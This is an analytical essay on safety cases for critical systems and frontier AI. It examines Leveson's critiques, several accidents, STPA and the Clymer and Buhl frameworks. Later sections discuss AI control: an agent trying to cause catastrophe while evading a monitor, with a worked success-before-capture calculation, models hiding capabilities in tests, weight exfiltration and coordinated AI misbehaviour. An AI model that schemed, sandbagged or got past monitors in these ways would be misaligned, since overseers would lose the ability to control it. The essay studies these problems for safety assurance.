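Leveson argues most clearly against relying on such numbers in *Certification of Safety-Critical Systems*, a 2023 article written with Thomas. They explain that engineers traditionally calculate a system's risk by combining the failure probabilities of its parts, assuming that the parts fail independently. Software makes this calculation invalid because it links parts that the engineers treated as independent, and because it can cause an accident without failing, while doing exactly what its specification says.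 The people who now supervise computers also make errors whose rate nobody knows how to estimate. A developer therefore cannot use this method to establish a probability of harm for such a system.

Wilkinson pointed out that not all safety goals are numerical. British law has long required employers to ensure safety "so far as is reasonably practicable", and employers do not need to calculate a probability to argue in a safety case that they have met this standard. The objection therefore applies only to safety cases that use numerical targets.

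It does affect AI proposals that use such targets, such as Buhl and colleagues' one in ten million per year. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show by observation, with 95% confidence, that *p* is below the target, a developer needs enough catastrophe-free years for this chance to fall to 0.05 when *p* equals the target, which is about 3/*p* years. The same formula gives about 3,000 flight hours without an undetected error for the aircraft equipment, which a test programme could manage, but about 30 million years for the AI model. An AI developer therefore has to argue from what the model can do, and any final probability will rest heavily on expert judgement.

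### Arguments written after the design

Leveson's remaining objection is that a company that writes its safety case after finishing the design will use it to defend the design rather than to improve it. Early design decisions have the largest effect on safety and are the hardest to reverse. Engineers who assess a finished design have a strong incentive to choose a minor patch that they can defend as safe enough over a better solution that would require rework.

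Habli and colleagues dismiss the premise that companies write safety cases only at the end of development. Researchers at Adelard had said in 2000 that safety case work should be an integral part of development and continue throughout a system's life. Actual projects can be harder to classify. On Chambers's railway project, 50 people worked for three years and kept a hazard log from the start. He checked at the end that they had closed every hazard, and wrote the safety case as a summary. Leveson replied that everyone writes a final report and that this was not what she meant by a safety case.

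Leveson defines safety cases narrowly, which makes her objection easier to defend but limits what it applies to. Under the European rail standard that Chambers followed, his document is called a safety case. Peter Ladkin, a professor at Bielefeld, reviewed British regulations and guidance, a European standard and a military standard, and found five meanings of the term. Leveson's objection applies to only some of them.

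The objection does apply to the Nimrod, which had flown for about thirty years before anyone wrote its safety case. A company deciding whether to release an AI model it has already trained is in a similar position, because adding a filter is much cheaper than training a new model. The objection is much weaker if the company starts the safety case before training and is willing to change its plans.

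### Arguing that the system is unsafe

Leveson proposed reversing the task, so that the people responsible for assurance try to show that the system is unsafe. The designers already have reasons for thinking it will work, so safety engineers contribute most when they take the opposite view and look for hazards. They should do this early enough to influence the design.

Leveson wanted to keep fixed rules. Electrical codes, for example, record what engineers learned from past accidents, and making engineers rediscover those lessons on each project would be expensive and error-prone. Lord Cullen also wanted some detailed rules alongside the goals.

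McDermid and Kelly advise arguing that "the risks are controlled", which changes the claim at the top of the safety case. Leveson's proposal goes further by changing how the people who write the case spend their time. But a search that finds no problems doesn't prove that a system is safe. To decide whether the search was good enough, somebody still needs an explanation of what the searchers looked for and why it was sufficient. That explanation is a large part of a safety case, so her remedy works better inside a safety case than as a replacement for one.

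Wilkinson thought most of Leveson's recommendations were sensible. He said that experienced practitioners already accepted them and that mature regimes such as Britain's had mostly put them into practice. This was too generous, at least for defence, given what the military air regulator's auditors found before the Niteworks study.

He was right that Leveson relied too heavily on the Nimrod safety case. One badly executed safety case shows that the method can fail, but not how often it fails or whether another method would have done better. He also pointed out that she paid little attention to the role of an effective regulator.

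### Regulators who can reject a safety case

By 2014 Leveson had added an objection about regulators. She doubted that American agencies could find people able to evaluate safety cases, or that the government would pay for enough of these people. She also said that some companies promoting safety cases in the United States wanted to escape rigorous procedures and save money on hazard analysis. This was her impression from calls she received after publishing her paper, so it can't show how common the motive was.

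Wilkinson regarded a strong regulator as essential, and said that British and Australian offshore regulators seemed to have higher status and pay than their American counterparts. He and Leveson therefore agreed that a strong regulator was needed but differed on whether the United States could provide one. Hopkins, an Australian sociologist of industrial disasters, wrote *Explaining "Safety Case"* for the Chemical Safety Board's debate. It lists five basic features of a safety case regime: a framework for managing hazards, a duty to make the case to the regulator, workforce involvement, a general duty of care on the operator, and a competent and independent regulator. On this view, a law that requires safety cases without providing anyone able to reject them includes only part of the system.

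Sujan and colleagues found that where companies or regulators lacked expertise, companies could produce overcomplicated, unfocused safety cases written mainly to comply.

The Ladbroke Grove crash in London shows why independence matters as well. On 5 October 1999 a commuter train passed a red signal and hit an express, and 31 people died. Drivers had passed the same signal at red eight times in the previous six years. Britain already required railway safety cases, but Railtrack, which owned the track and earned much of its income from the train operators, judged those operators' cases. New regulations in 2000 gave that job to HSE.

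The crash also exposes a weakness that careful review before approval cannot fix. Each time a driver passed the signal, the railway had new evidence of a known danger, but nobody acted on it effectively. A safety case is of little use in that situation unless its owner must reopen it after such events.

### Kelly's seven traps

Tim Kelly's 2008 article *Are Safety Cases Working?* names seven traps:

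- **The apologetic safety case** explains away known faults so that the developer doesn't have to redesign the system.
- **The document-centric view** treats a finished document as the goal.
- **The approximation to the truth** smooths over awkward details, for example by claiming that all hazards are under control and referring the reader to the hazard log.
- **The prescriptive safety case** has become routine, with a great deal of detail and no convincing argument.
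- **Safety case shelf-ware** goes on a shelf and stays there.
- **The imbalance of skills** arises when people can write safety cases but too few can challenge them.
- **The illusion of pictures** leads readers to trust a safety case because its diagrams are impressive.

Haddon-Cave's twelve shortcomings overlap considerably with Kelly's traps, but two of the traps make additional points. The apologetic safety case is the result Leveson feared from late assessment, and Kelly, who supports safety cases, described it a few years before her paper. The imbalance of skills means that a company can appoint an independent reviewer and still get no real criticism, which may help explain why the Nimrod's independent adviser made so little difference.

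### Hazards without a broken part

Piper Alpha is an example of the kind of danger that a search for hazards must be able to find. On 6 July 1988, maintenance workers on the platform removed a safety valve from a pump and closed the open pipe with a metal plate. That evening the other pump stopped. The night shift started the first pump, knowing that maintenance was planned on it but not that the valve was missing. Cullen concluded that gas leaking past the plate most probably caused the first explosion.

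The night shift's command would have been safe if the pump had been in the condition they believed it was in. This hazard, perhaps like the Nimrod's, did not depend on a broken part, so it is more useful to ask how someone could come to start the pump at the wrong time.

Leveson developed a hazard analysis method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), around questions of this kind. It treats accidents as the result of unsafe control over a system, whether or not a component has failed. A controller can be a person, a program or an organisation. It receives feedback and gives commands based on its model of the process it controls.

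The analysis has four steps, which the office assistant M, whose emails an employee must approve, can illustrate.

1. The analysts define the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. The loss here is that outsiders obtain customer records. The hazard is that a record ends up somewhere an outsider can open it.
2. They draw the control structure, meaning who controls what, with which commands and what feedback. The employee approves or rejects M's emails after reading a preview. The IT team sets M's permissions, reads its logs and can switch it off.
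3. They take each command and ask how it could be unsafe. STPA gives four possibilities, shown in the table below.
4. They work out why each unsafe command might occur, and what would prevent it.

| How the command could be unsafe | Employee approves an email | IT team switches M off |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | No leak, but work is delayed | M goes on sending records after the first leak |
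| Given when it causes harm | The email contains customer records | M stops while moving records and leaves a copy in an open folder |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | The employee approves the text before M attaches a file | The records have already left |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | One approval covers every later reply in the conversation | The team restarts M before correcting its permissions |

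The employee may approve an email containing customer records because the preview shows the message but not the attachment. The employee may also have stopped reading after approving two hundred harmless emails that day, or may believe that M removes customer records by itself. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, and none involves a fault in the approval software.

This changes the safety case given earlier for M. Its goal G2 said that M cannot send an email without a person's approval, and a software test was enough to support it. After the analysis, the developer would also have to show that employees notice customer records in the emails they approve. The developer could get evidence by planting fake records in drafts and counting how many the employees catch. Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani pair the methods in this way in *Combining GSN and STPA for Safety Arguments*, using STPA to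 identify the hazards and GSN to document the argument.

Analysts using STPA might still miss the shared folder that copies itself to a contractor's computer. The method gives them a chance to list every place M can write to, but if they leave the folder out of the drawing, the later steps will not add it.

### STPA in AI safety

Leveson's work reached AI researchers before most of the safety case proposals appeared. Roel Dobbe's chapter *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) draws seven lessons from system safety, the engineering field she helped build, and applies them to the design and governance of AI. In 2023 Leonie Koessler and Jonas Schuett reviewed ten risk assessment techniques from other industries, including STPA, that companies developing artificial general intelligence could use. Neither publication set out to analyse a particular safety case.

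In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), Simon Mylius applied STPA to the scenario from *A sketch of an AI control safety case*, in which Korbak and colleagues argue that a company can use an AI agent internally even if the agent tries to cause harm. Mylius listed the unsafe control actions in that scenario and traced how some of them could occur. He concluded that STPA can identify causes that a less structured analysis may miss, and recommended it as a complement to capability thresholds and model evaluations.

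This is the closest anyone in this group came to using Leveson's remedy on an AI safety case, and the causes it identifies could become new claims or defeaters, but it is still a worked example. To learn whether a good team finds more with STPA than without it, researchers would have to give the same system to separate teams, with and without STPA, and compare their results. Leveson and Thomas point to STPA's rapid adoption by industry, but adoption is no stronger as evidence for STPA than it was for safety cases, where it was also the main evidence.

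Mylius also suggested that language models could do more of the analysis, leaving less for human experts. That would make the analysis easier to repeat for each new model. But if hazard analysis works partly by making engineers think through their own system, as Habli and colleagues suspect safety cases do, a company could end up with a longer list of hazards and engineers who understand them less well.

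## The 2024 framework that proposed risk cases for AI

Leveson wanted the people responsible for assurance to look for reasons why a system might be unsafe. In March 2024, Clymer and colleagues proposed giving that job to independent experts. Whenever an AI developer submits a safety case, these experts would write a second document arguing that the system is dangerous. Clymer and colleagues called this document a "risk case", a term they took from the Nimrod review, where Haddon-Cave had used it as a new name for the safety case itself.

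The recommendation fills about a page of a paper more than seventy pages long. Most of the rest explains how a developer should argue that its system is safe.

### Six steps and four kinds of argument

Clymer and colleagues want a developer to show that its system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, during a fixed period of use. The estimated probability must be below a limit, and their example is 0.1%. If the period is a year, this limit is ten thousand times the one in Buhl and colleagues' sketch, though both figures are illustrations.

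The developer works through six steps:

1. Describe the whole system, including its models, other software and staff, and the setting in which it will operate.
2. Break the claim that it "won't cause a catastrophe" into specific outcomes to rule out. One example is a model copying its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, off the company's servers.
3. Justify the assumptions that do not depend on how the AI behaves, such as the claim that outsiders cannot steal the weights.
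4. Divide the system into subsystems small enough to analyse, such as one AI agent and the program that monitors it.
5. Show that each subsystem is unlikely to cause an unacceptable outcome on its own.
6. Show that subsystems are unlikely to cause one together, for example by attacking all at once so that staff cannot respond in time.

The steps resemble methods such as failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers examine the parts of a system one at a time to find how each could fail. Leveson developed STPA for accidents that these methods can miss because no part breaks. Step 6 partly addresses such accidents by covering what the parts could do in combination.

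The developer can use four kinds of argument for the last two steps. Clymer and colleagues explain them by asking why a robber will not steal a diamond.

| Argument | The developer's claim | Why the diamond is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The AI could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without restrictions | The robber is an infant |
| Control | The AI could not cause one given the restrictions around it, such as monitoring | The robber is in jail |
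| Trustworthiness | The AI could cause one, but it reliably behaves as intended | The robber does not steal |
| Deference | AI advisers at least as credible as human decision-makers judge the system safe | The head of the security firm vouches for it |

They expect developers to rely on arguments further down the table as models improve. Inability arguments can be strong and need little new research, but a model that could do half of a large economy's cognitive work would probably also have some dangerous capabilities. Trustworthiness arguments for advanced systems will probably need fundamental research advances. Deference arguments depend on the same advances, because someone must first show that the AI adviser is trustworthy.

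### Threats missing from the list

An inability argument starts with a red team listing the ways that users or the AI could cause an unacceptable outcome. The team then designs harmless "proxy tasks", chosen so that a model unable to do them could not cause such an outcome either. The developer trains the model on these tasks to bring out any ability it might be hiding, then checks that it still fails.

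All of this depends on the red team's list. Clymer and colleagues accept that red teams will miss some threats, so they add a claim that the team is "sufficiently competitive" with the people and AI systems that might look for a way to cause harm. The developer must support this claim, and can allow for future improvements by showing that the model fails even at much easier versions of the tasks. The example of the office assistant M needed the same kind of correction, which turned an assumption about the ways out of the network into a claim with its own evidence. Clymer and colleagues cite neither Leveson nor Haddon-Cave for this step, so it matches the lesson from Nimrod but may not have come from it.

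Leveson's work has more influence on Clymer and colleagues' trustworthiness arguments. They cite a later publication of hers to support the claim that testing is necessary but not sufficient, since far more cars are on the road than any manufacturer can test thoroughly, and rare failures may appear only after release. They propose designing the system so that several AIs would have to misbehave at once to cause a catastrophe. The developer must then show that simultaneous misbehaviour is unlikely by listing its possible causes and ruling them out one at a time. This is an argument change, although the lesson comes from safety engineering in general, not from a failed safety case. The developer also has to rely on another list, and Clymer and colleagues call their own example "likely incomplete".

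A calculation from their paper shows how much a missing entry can matter. It concerns an AI agent that might try to cause a catastrophe by itself, at a company that will withdraw all its AI systems the first time it catches a serious attempt. Each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, gets caught with probability *c*, or fails unnoticed. If the attempts are independent, the chance that one succeeds before the company catches any is

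*s* + (1 − *s* − *c*)*s* + (1 − *s* − *c*)²*s* + … = *s* / (*s* + *c*).

Suppose the developer measures *s* as 1% and *c* as 49%, so the chance of success before capture is 2%. If it also estimates a 4% chance that the agent makes any serious attempt, the overall risk is 0.08%, just under the example limit of 0.1%. Even if the developer's tests and arithmetic are correct, its red team could have missed a way past the monitor. If outside experts find one that raises *s* to 5% and lowers *c* to 45%, the chance of success before capture becomes 10% and the overall risk becomes 0.4%, four times the limit.

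The attempts are not fully independent, because an agent may learn from the ones that nobody notices. Clymer and colleagues suggest allowing for this by giving the AI some practice attempts before measuring its success rate. This makes the estimate more cautious, but the estimate still covers only the strategies that someone has thought of.

### Putting an AI system "on trial"

Clymer and colleagues, citing Leveson, write that under the usual review process, safety arguments often omit important threats and evaluators may not notice. They add that Haddon-Cave had a similar concern and wanted to turn safety cases into risk cases.

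Clymer and colleagues then recommend that a competent group of third-party experts write an adversarial risk case. Ideally, the two sides would reply to each other several times and meet in person, and the evaluators would decide based on both documents. They compare this process to putting the AI system "on trial". Regulators could pay red-teaming organisations so that at least as much expert effort goes into the risk case as into the safety case.

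The last of Haddon-Cave's recommendations on safety cases, 22.6, supplied a new definition: "A Risk Case is reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP" (as low as reasonably practicable). He did not propose anything like a trial, because whoever writes his Risk Case still argues for a reassuring conclusion, not against one as in an adversarial risk case.

The two proposals also disagree about whether outsiders should write the case. Haddon-Cave wanted the regulator and the armed forces to write the Risk Case themselves, because consultants knew too little about the aircraft. Clymer and colleagues want outside authors as a check on the developer's account. Both concerns are reasonable, and an outside team that knew the system well would address both. Haddon-Cave's complaint that safety cases were self-fulfilling prophecies would have been a better source for the adversarial proposal.

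Clymer and colleagues model the deliberation on the advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which correspond to the jury in the trial analogy. They single out four features: the members are third-party experts, outsiders can often take part, discussions go on the public record unless they involve sensitive intellectual property, and there is a formal vote. None of these gives anyone the job of arguing against approval, so the prosecutor's role is the new part of the proposal.

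### Whether a second document answers Leveson

The people who write an adversarial risk case succeed when they find a problem, which gives them a reason to look that an ordinary reviewer may lack. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*, studied safety work that gives people more confidence than its findings justify. From three accidents and a series of deaths in an Australian insulation programme, they identified seven conditions that seemed to produce this unjustified confidence, one of which was that the analysts succeeded by finding nothing wrong.

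However, the developer's own authors would still choose the evidence and expect to conclude that the system is safe, so the proposal does not reduce their confirmation bias and relies on someone else to correct its effects. The developer might even search less carefully, knowing that another team will do so. Something similar happened in the Australian programme, in which four people died while installing home insulation in 2009 and 2010. The government department had hired risk consultants. The consultants later said they had only run a process in which officials identified the risks, while the officials said they had relied on the consultants as experts. The finished risk register did not include workplace safety.

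The outside team would also need access to more than the developer's safety case. Experts who read only the Nimrod safety case could not have discovered that the dry bay had no fire suppression. Clymer and colleagues discuss how to fund risk cases, but not what access the people writing them should have to the model, the developer's staff or its records.

Timing is another difficulty. Leveson wanted the search for hazards to begin early enough to influence the design, but an adversarial risk case arrives with the safety case, when the developer is asking for permission to deploy. Clymer and colleagues mention that their framework could also apply to decisions about whether to continue training a model. If regulators asked for a risk case at that point, the objection would be much weaker.

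The comparison with a trial could also mislead evaluators about the burden of proof, because a criminal court presumes the defendant innocent, while the reader of a safety case should presume the system unsafe. In 2003, insulating foam struck the wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch. According to the accident investigators, whom Rae and Alexander quote, managers required engineers to prove that the strike was dangerous instead of asking for proof that the shuttle was safe. Columbia broke up on re-entry. An evaluator who makes the same mistake could treat a weak risk case as evidence of safety, even if it was weak only because its writers had too little time or access. Clymer and colleagues do not explain how to guard against this.

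The proposal therefore partly answers Leveson. It makes evaluators more likely to notice a missing threat if the outside team is competent and well informed, but it does little to make developers look for threats themselves.

### Where the risk case fits in the framework

Clymer and colleagues' longest example takes a safety case through all six steps, none of which requires a risk case. In the first step, evaluators decide whether to approve deployment based on the evidence the developer provides in the other five. The appendices are devoted to further arguments for safety.

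By the test set out earlier, the adversarial risk case is a process change. It adds an author and a document to the review, but a developer following the framework would make the same claims and offer the same evidence without it. Linking the risk case to the safety case would not be difficult. Each objection could appear on the safety case diagram as a defeater, and evaluators could withhold approval until the developer had answered it. This would change the argument too, and let later readers see which objections the developer had faced.

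### The dispute over the term

Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, not accompany them, and that authorities such as the Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected risk cases. They also make the fair criticism that Clymer and colleagues describe the idea in little detail.

Haddon-Cave did want risk cases to replace safety cases, with one document for each aircraft, so anyone who cites him in support of two should explain the difference. But two documents might still work better for AI.

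The claim about rejection has weaker support. Feakins and colleagues cite two sources for it, neither from the ministry. One is Rae and Alexander's paper, which mentions Haddon-Cave's proposed name but not the ministry's response to it. Rae and Alexander thought he had overlooked the confusion that renaming an established practice would cause, but they agreed that language and intent affect whether people find problems. The other is the Health Foundation's *Using Safety Cases in Industry and Healthcare* (2012), which Feakins and colleagues date to 2023. Its summary concerns what hospitals might gain from safety cases and the danger of the cases becoming a paper exercise.

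There is better evidence for a narrower claim, that the new name did not take hold in the ministry's own guidance. The ministry may have refused this recommendation, or accepted it and later dropped it. Either way, the name it did not adopt was for an existing document, so its decision is not evidence for or against paying outsiders to write an opposing one.

The York paper also offers no answer to the problem of confirmation bias at this point. Ibrahim Habli, one of its authors, had earlier written with Alexander and Hawkins that the risk of confirmation bias is a credible criticism of safety cases. That risk makes an adversarial document attractive, and a developer persuaded to drop the risk case would still need some other protection against it.

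So far the idea has gained more attention than use. Feakins and colleagues report that the 2025 International AI Safety Report, a survey of the science led by Yoshua Bengio, directly cites the recommendation, but they name no developer or regulator that has commissioned an adversarial risk case. They also say that later work at the UK AI Security Institute, such as the template for a cyber inability argument and the sketch of a control safety case, built on the framework's kinds of argument.

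In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt also used the word "risk" in a different proposal, a post on Redwood Research's blog titled "Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases". According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they harm people's reasoning, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. His preference for risk reports over safety cases puts him closer to Haddon-Cave than to Clymer and colleagues.

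### Hard standards and compliance

Clymer and colleagues also advise regulators to turn their guidelines for safety cases into "hard standards", meaning clear-cut requirements. In the summary of their recommendations they write "where appropriate", but in the detailed version they write "to the greatest extent possible", which is a much stronger demand. They argue that judgements about a whole safety case may lack objectivity, and that a definite requirement makes it easier to hold a company to account. In their example from aviation, a navigation system must place the aircraft within a circle of ten nautical miles' radius with a specified reliability.

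Feakins and colleagues reply that hard standards are rigid, that safety cases are supposed to change with the system, and that regulators adopted safety cases to get away from fixed rules. Their reply is too sweeping, since both Lord Cullen and Leveson saw a place for detailed rules. Clymer and colleagues also want each standard to include an explanation of how it connects to the safety argument behind it, which an ordinary rulebook may lack.

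The Nimrod review supports a more specific worry, that a hard standard gives auditors something easier to check than the argument behind it. In the review, Haddon-Cave criticized compliance-only safety cases and audits that checked process instead of substance. He quoted Major Holden, a former railway inspector, who told the Ladbroke Grove inquiry that audits tended to "chase paper trails" and that auditors rarely asked whether the safety case was adequate.

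Clymer and colleagues' own AI example has this problem. As they describe it, Anthropic had committed to securing its model weights if its AI systems became able to survive and replicate on the internet. They justify this standard by arguing that the systems are probably safe if they cannot replicate, or if the weights are secure and the company also monitors what the systems do on its servers. Once a system can replicate, the argument depends on both security and monitoring, but the standard covers only security. An auditor could therefore confirm full compliance without checking whether the company monitors its systems.

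The accidents that Rae and Alexander studied show how this can happen. For the batteries of the Boeing 787, the American aviation regulator set strict requirements but accepted relatively weak evidence that the company had met them. The safety assessment put the chance of a battery cell venting smoke at less than one in ten billion flight hours, but two batteries failed within the first 52,000 hours. On the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, specialists were standing by to run an extra test of the cement that sealed the well. The operator flew the specialists back to shore without running the test because a decision tree drawn up in advance did not call for it. The rig exploded that day, killing 11 people.

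Better-written standards would help in the Anthropic example, where anyone can see the missing condition by comparing the rule with the argument. They would not have been enough on the rig, where the decision tree was too general for the conditions in that well. Clymer and colleagues separately recommend that third-party auditors keep checking whether a safety case still holds and revoke a system's certification if new evidence undermines it. Regulators who adopt hard standards should let those auditors review and revoke the standards too, so that a company cannot defend an unsafe system by showing that it followed the rule.

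## The Centre for the Governance of AI on independent review

In a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Buhl and colleagues set out a wide plan for reviewing safety cases. One option in it is to pay outside experts to argue against an AI system, which Clymer and colleagues had proposed seven months earlier. Buhl and colleagues rely mainly on capable reviewers to protect safety cases from confirmation bias. That protection depends on how good the reviewers are and whether a developer may go ahead without them.

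### What the paper takes from the critics

Buhl and colleagues first mention Leveson when introducing safety cases. They report that she and others have criticized the method for giving a false sense of assurance, when it is very difficult to write an adequate safety case or review one effectively. They add that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective. This doesn't answer the criticism, because practitioners with a false sense of assurance would say the same. By the test set out earlier, the criticism is only cited at this point, since nothing Buhl and colleagues recommend would change without it.

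They draw more on the critics when they discuss institutions. They say a core lesson from other industries is that a capable review body is essential, because errors and confirmation bias may otherwise seriously damage safety cases. They cite Haddon-Cave, Hopkins, Leveson and the 2017 study by Rinehart and co-authors. They think the lesson may apply even more strongly to frontier AI, because the technology is so new and complex that reviewers will have to rely more than usual on their own judgement. Their call for better reviewers is a process change, since they give this lesson as the reason for it.

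The focus on independent review reflects only part of what critics of safety cases recommended. Hopkins treated a competent, independent regulator as a basic part of any safety case regime. But Haddon-Cave also wanted operators and maintainers to help write the case, and Leveson wanted engineers to look for hazards while they could still change the design. Reviewing a finished safety case can't replace either of these.

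### Separating writers from reviewers

Buhl and colleagues outline an internal process in which a designated team writes the safety case, a review team evaluates and approves it, and senior management makes the decision. They suggest that companies could assign these roles using the Three Lines Model, a common way of dividing responsibility for risk. The first line is the staff who run the business and manage its risks day to day. Specialists in the second line advise and challenge them, and internal auditors in the third line tell the board whether the first two lines are doing their jobs. For a safety case, the AI system's developers might write it, a risk team might review it, and the auditors might check that the review was more than a formality.

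All three lines are part of the same company. Buhl and colleagues recognise that independence and expertise can conflict, because an ethics board is more independent than an internal safety team but may have less time and hands-on experience with the models.

The Nimrod project shows that separate roles do not guarantee a proper review. The ministry's project team was supposed to check BAE Systems' analysis. According to the review's summary, as reposted by Parallel Project Training, the team put a relatively junior person in charge of the task, did not read BAE Systems' reports carefully, and did not properly appoint an independent safety adviser to audit the case. The Independent reported Haddon-Cave's finding that QinetiQ, the independent adviser, had failed to read the reports or check the work properly, and had signed the work off when it was "manifestly inappropriate to do so".

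Beyond organisational separation, Buhl and colleagues want a review body that ideally knows both frontier AI and risk assessment, has time to examine a case in depth, can demand information and has access to the model. They also want reviewers to verify some of the evidence themselves, for example by repeating a few of the capability tests. Of these measures, verification would have protected the Nimrod most, because a reviewer who had to confirm that the dry bay had fire suppression would have needed to look inside it.

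Outside organisations could supply a piece of evidence, such as an audit of the company's governance, advise the reviewer on a specialist question, or review the whole case. Buhl and colleagues also mention including third parties in writing safety cases, which needs more caution. Haddon-Cave recalled in 2017 that an assistant chief inspector of railways had told the Ladbroke Grove inquiry that using outside consultants to produce safety cases was "completely ineffective". A developer would repeat that mistake by hiring a firm to write its entire case, but not by buying one audit report.

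The Centre also recommends written guidelines to help reviewers spot common pitfalls, citing as one example guidance from the Military Aviation Authority, whose manual reprints Haddon-Cave's list of twelve shortcomings in safety cases. A similar list would at least prompt AI reviewers to ask who wrote the safety case and whether anyone who runs the system had seen it.

### Starting early and updating

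Buhl and colleagues want developers to begin a safety case while planning a training run and to keep it up to date after release. Sketching the argument early can show which safeguards to build into the model, such as removing dangerous material from its training data, and where the developer still lacks evidence. After release, the developer compares the case's claims with what happens in use. If the case relies on the model refusing a certain share of harmful requests, for instance, the developer should measure how often it refuses them. Updates could come at regular intervals or after a trigger, such as the discovery of a new jailbreak (a way of getting a model to ignore its restrictions).

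This practice largely addresses Leveson's objection to arguments written after the design. It would also have helped before the Ladbroke Grove crash, when the railway had received repeated warnings. Buhl and colleagues attribute the practice to general guidance on safety cases, including Tim Kelly's, rather than to any accident. They may have learned the lesson through that guidance.

### Whether developers need reviewers before they start

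Buhl and colleagues most firmly recommend that developers commit to holding back future generations of models until internal reviewers have approved a safety case for each one. For the next generation, they say only that companies could consider such a commitment. They say safety cases can be used in decisions before there is an effective review system or any third-party involvement, which they regard as a later goal. But they warn decision-makers not to rely too heavily on safety cases until reviewers have enough capacity.

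There are good reasons to start using safety cases before reviewers are ready. People learn to review safety cases by reviewing them, so a company that waited for experienced reviewers might wait indefinitely. Meanwhile, it would probably keep releasing models based on test results that nobody had assembled into an argument. Even a poor argument would give critics something specific to challenge. Buhl and colleagues sensibly propose limiting the risk of starting early by having provisional review bodies give advice at first and receive the power to decide later.

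Calling a safety case experimental may not prevent the false confidence that Haddon-Cave warned about, because managers can't easily use a document without relying on it. They will have a report concluding that the model is safe, and a commercial reason to believe it. Buhl and colleagues do not define "sufficient capacity", and under self-regulation, the company that wants to release the model also judges whether its reviewers are good enough.

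Their position is also hard to reconcile with their claim that sufficiently advanced systems should not be deployed until somebody can produce an adequate safety case for them. Someone has to judge whether the case is adequate, and if capable review is essential for that, as they say, then it is a prerequisite for the most dangerous systems after all.

For other systems, their warning would be easier to follow if a safety case could count against releasing a model, but not in favour of it, until the reviewers are capable. A serious gap is real even if inexperienced reviewers find it, but their failure to find one is little evidence that none exists. Under this rule, the company would have to justify the release on whatever grounds it used before, without claiming that a safety case had settled the matter.

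### The lessons in the sample safety case

The sample safety case makes an inability argument for a widely available language model. Buhl and colleagues break this argument into capability "red lines" and call for evidence that the model crosses none of them.

Two features of the sample match lessons from accidents. The developer has to report how it identified the risks and include external verification, which could reveal dangers its own staff had missed. The safety case also expires once improvements to the system exceed the case's margin, so the developer can't leave it unrevised for years. Buhl and colleagues don't link either feature to an accident, and neither depends on their references to Haddon-Cave and Leveson.

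A third feature could mislead a reader. The system description includes an AI monitor that reports suspected misuse to a member of staff, but none of the five items of evidence specifically addresses whether the monitor works or whether the employee acts on its reports. An inability argument does not need the monitor, because the model is supposed to be harmless without it. But an untested safeguard can still reassure people, as the Nimrod's non-existent fire suppression could.

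The objective is weaker than it needed to be. Elsewhere in the paper, Buhl and colleagues explain that other industries often divide risk into three bands. Risks in the top band are unacceptable, those in the bottom band need no further action, and those in between must be kept as low as reasonably practicable, meaning that the operator has to take every reasonable measure against them. The sample sets only one limit, between acceptable and unacceptable, so a developer whose risk fell just below it would have no further duty to reduce that risk. Haddon-Cave's definition of a Risk Case used the "as low as reasonably practicable" standard, so including the middle band would have applied a lesson from his review in the argument itself with little extra work.

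### The limit of one in ten million

The sample limits the yearly probability of an event that kills at least 1,000 people to one in ten million (10⁻⁷). Buhl and colleagues do not combine the failure rates of a system's parts to reach this figure, the method that Leveson and Thomas rejected, but they do not explain how else a developer could derive such a small probability from capability tests.

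Later research at the Centre indicates how large the gap is. Luca Righetti considered a scenario in which AI increased the share of science graduates able to synthesize a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also helped them plan an attack. He estimated that the yearly chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, according to the Centre's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). That increase would add 12,000 expected deaths a year, which implies that an average epidemic in his model would kill more than a million people.

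Suppose a model has passed all its tests, but there is still a probability *m* that it can give this kind of help. The yearly risk from this one danger is then *m* multiplied by the increase of 0.85 percentage points. To stay within the limit, the developer needs

*m* × 0.0085 < 0.0000001,

which means that *m* must be below about one in 85,000. Righetti's estimate is very uncertain, as he and his reviewers acknowledge, and it concerns AI systems in general, not a single model. But even if he overstated the danger a hundredfold, the developer would have to be sure of its test results to within about one chance in 850, for this danger alone. Buhl and colleagues themselves report significant disagreement among experts about whether capability tests measure what they are supposed to.

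They also expect early safety cases to use broader, qualitative objectives or capability thresholds, and to move towards direct measures of risk as methods improve. The sample therefore combines an early kind of argument with an objective that may only become usable much later. A reviewer could still work backwards from the number, as above, and ask how much confidence the tests would have to provide. However, the developer should not claim in its conclusion that it has met the limit.

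A company that chooses its own limit also has a conflict of interest. Buhl and colleagues want reviewers to assess the objectives in that situation. In a 2025 survey by the Centre, experts generally agreed that several stakeholders should set the thresholds.

### Compliance reviews

Members of the Centre returned to outside review in May 2025, when Homewood, Williams and colleagues proposed in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that an independent party check whether a company follows its own safety framework. The colleagues included Jonas Schuett, one of Buhl's co-authors.

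Homewood and colleagues warn that reviewers have reasons to be lenient, because they want to keep large clients and may also sell them other services. They add that employees may hold back information because they fear retaliation, expect nothing to change or stand to gain financially from a release. They recommend choosing reviewers who do no other paid work for the company and giving staff anonymous ways to raise concerns.

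Finding people with the right skills is difficult too. According to the Centre for the Governance of AI, the four largest accounting firms have plenty of experience with compliance reviews but little knowledge of frontier AI, while specialist AI evaluation firms know frontier AI well but have little experience with compliance reviews. The Centre suggests using both together, which is a practical response to what Kelly called the imbalance of skills.

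A compliance review doesn't cover whether the framework is good enough, which Homewood and colleagues leave to separate "adequacy reviews". A safety case, as Buhl and colleagues describe it, has to cover that too. Reviewers who look only at compliance could repeat the fault Haddon-Cave found in military audits, which checked process instead of substance.

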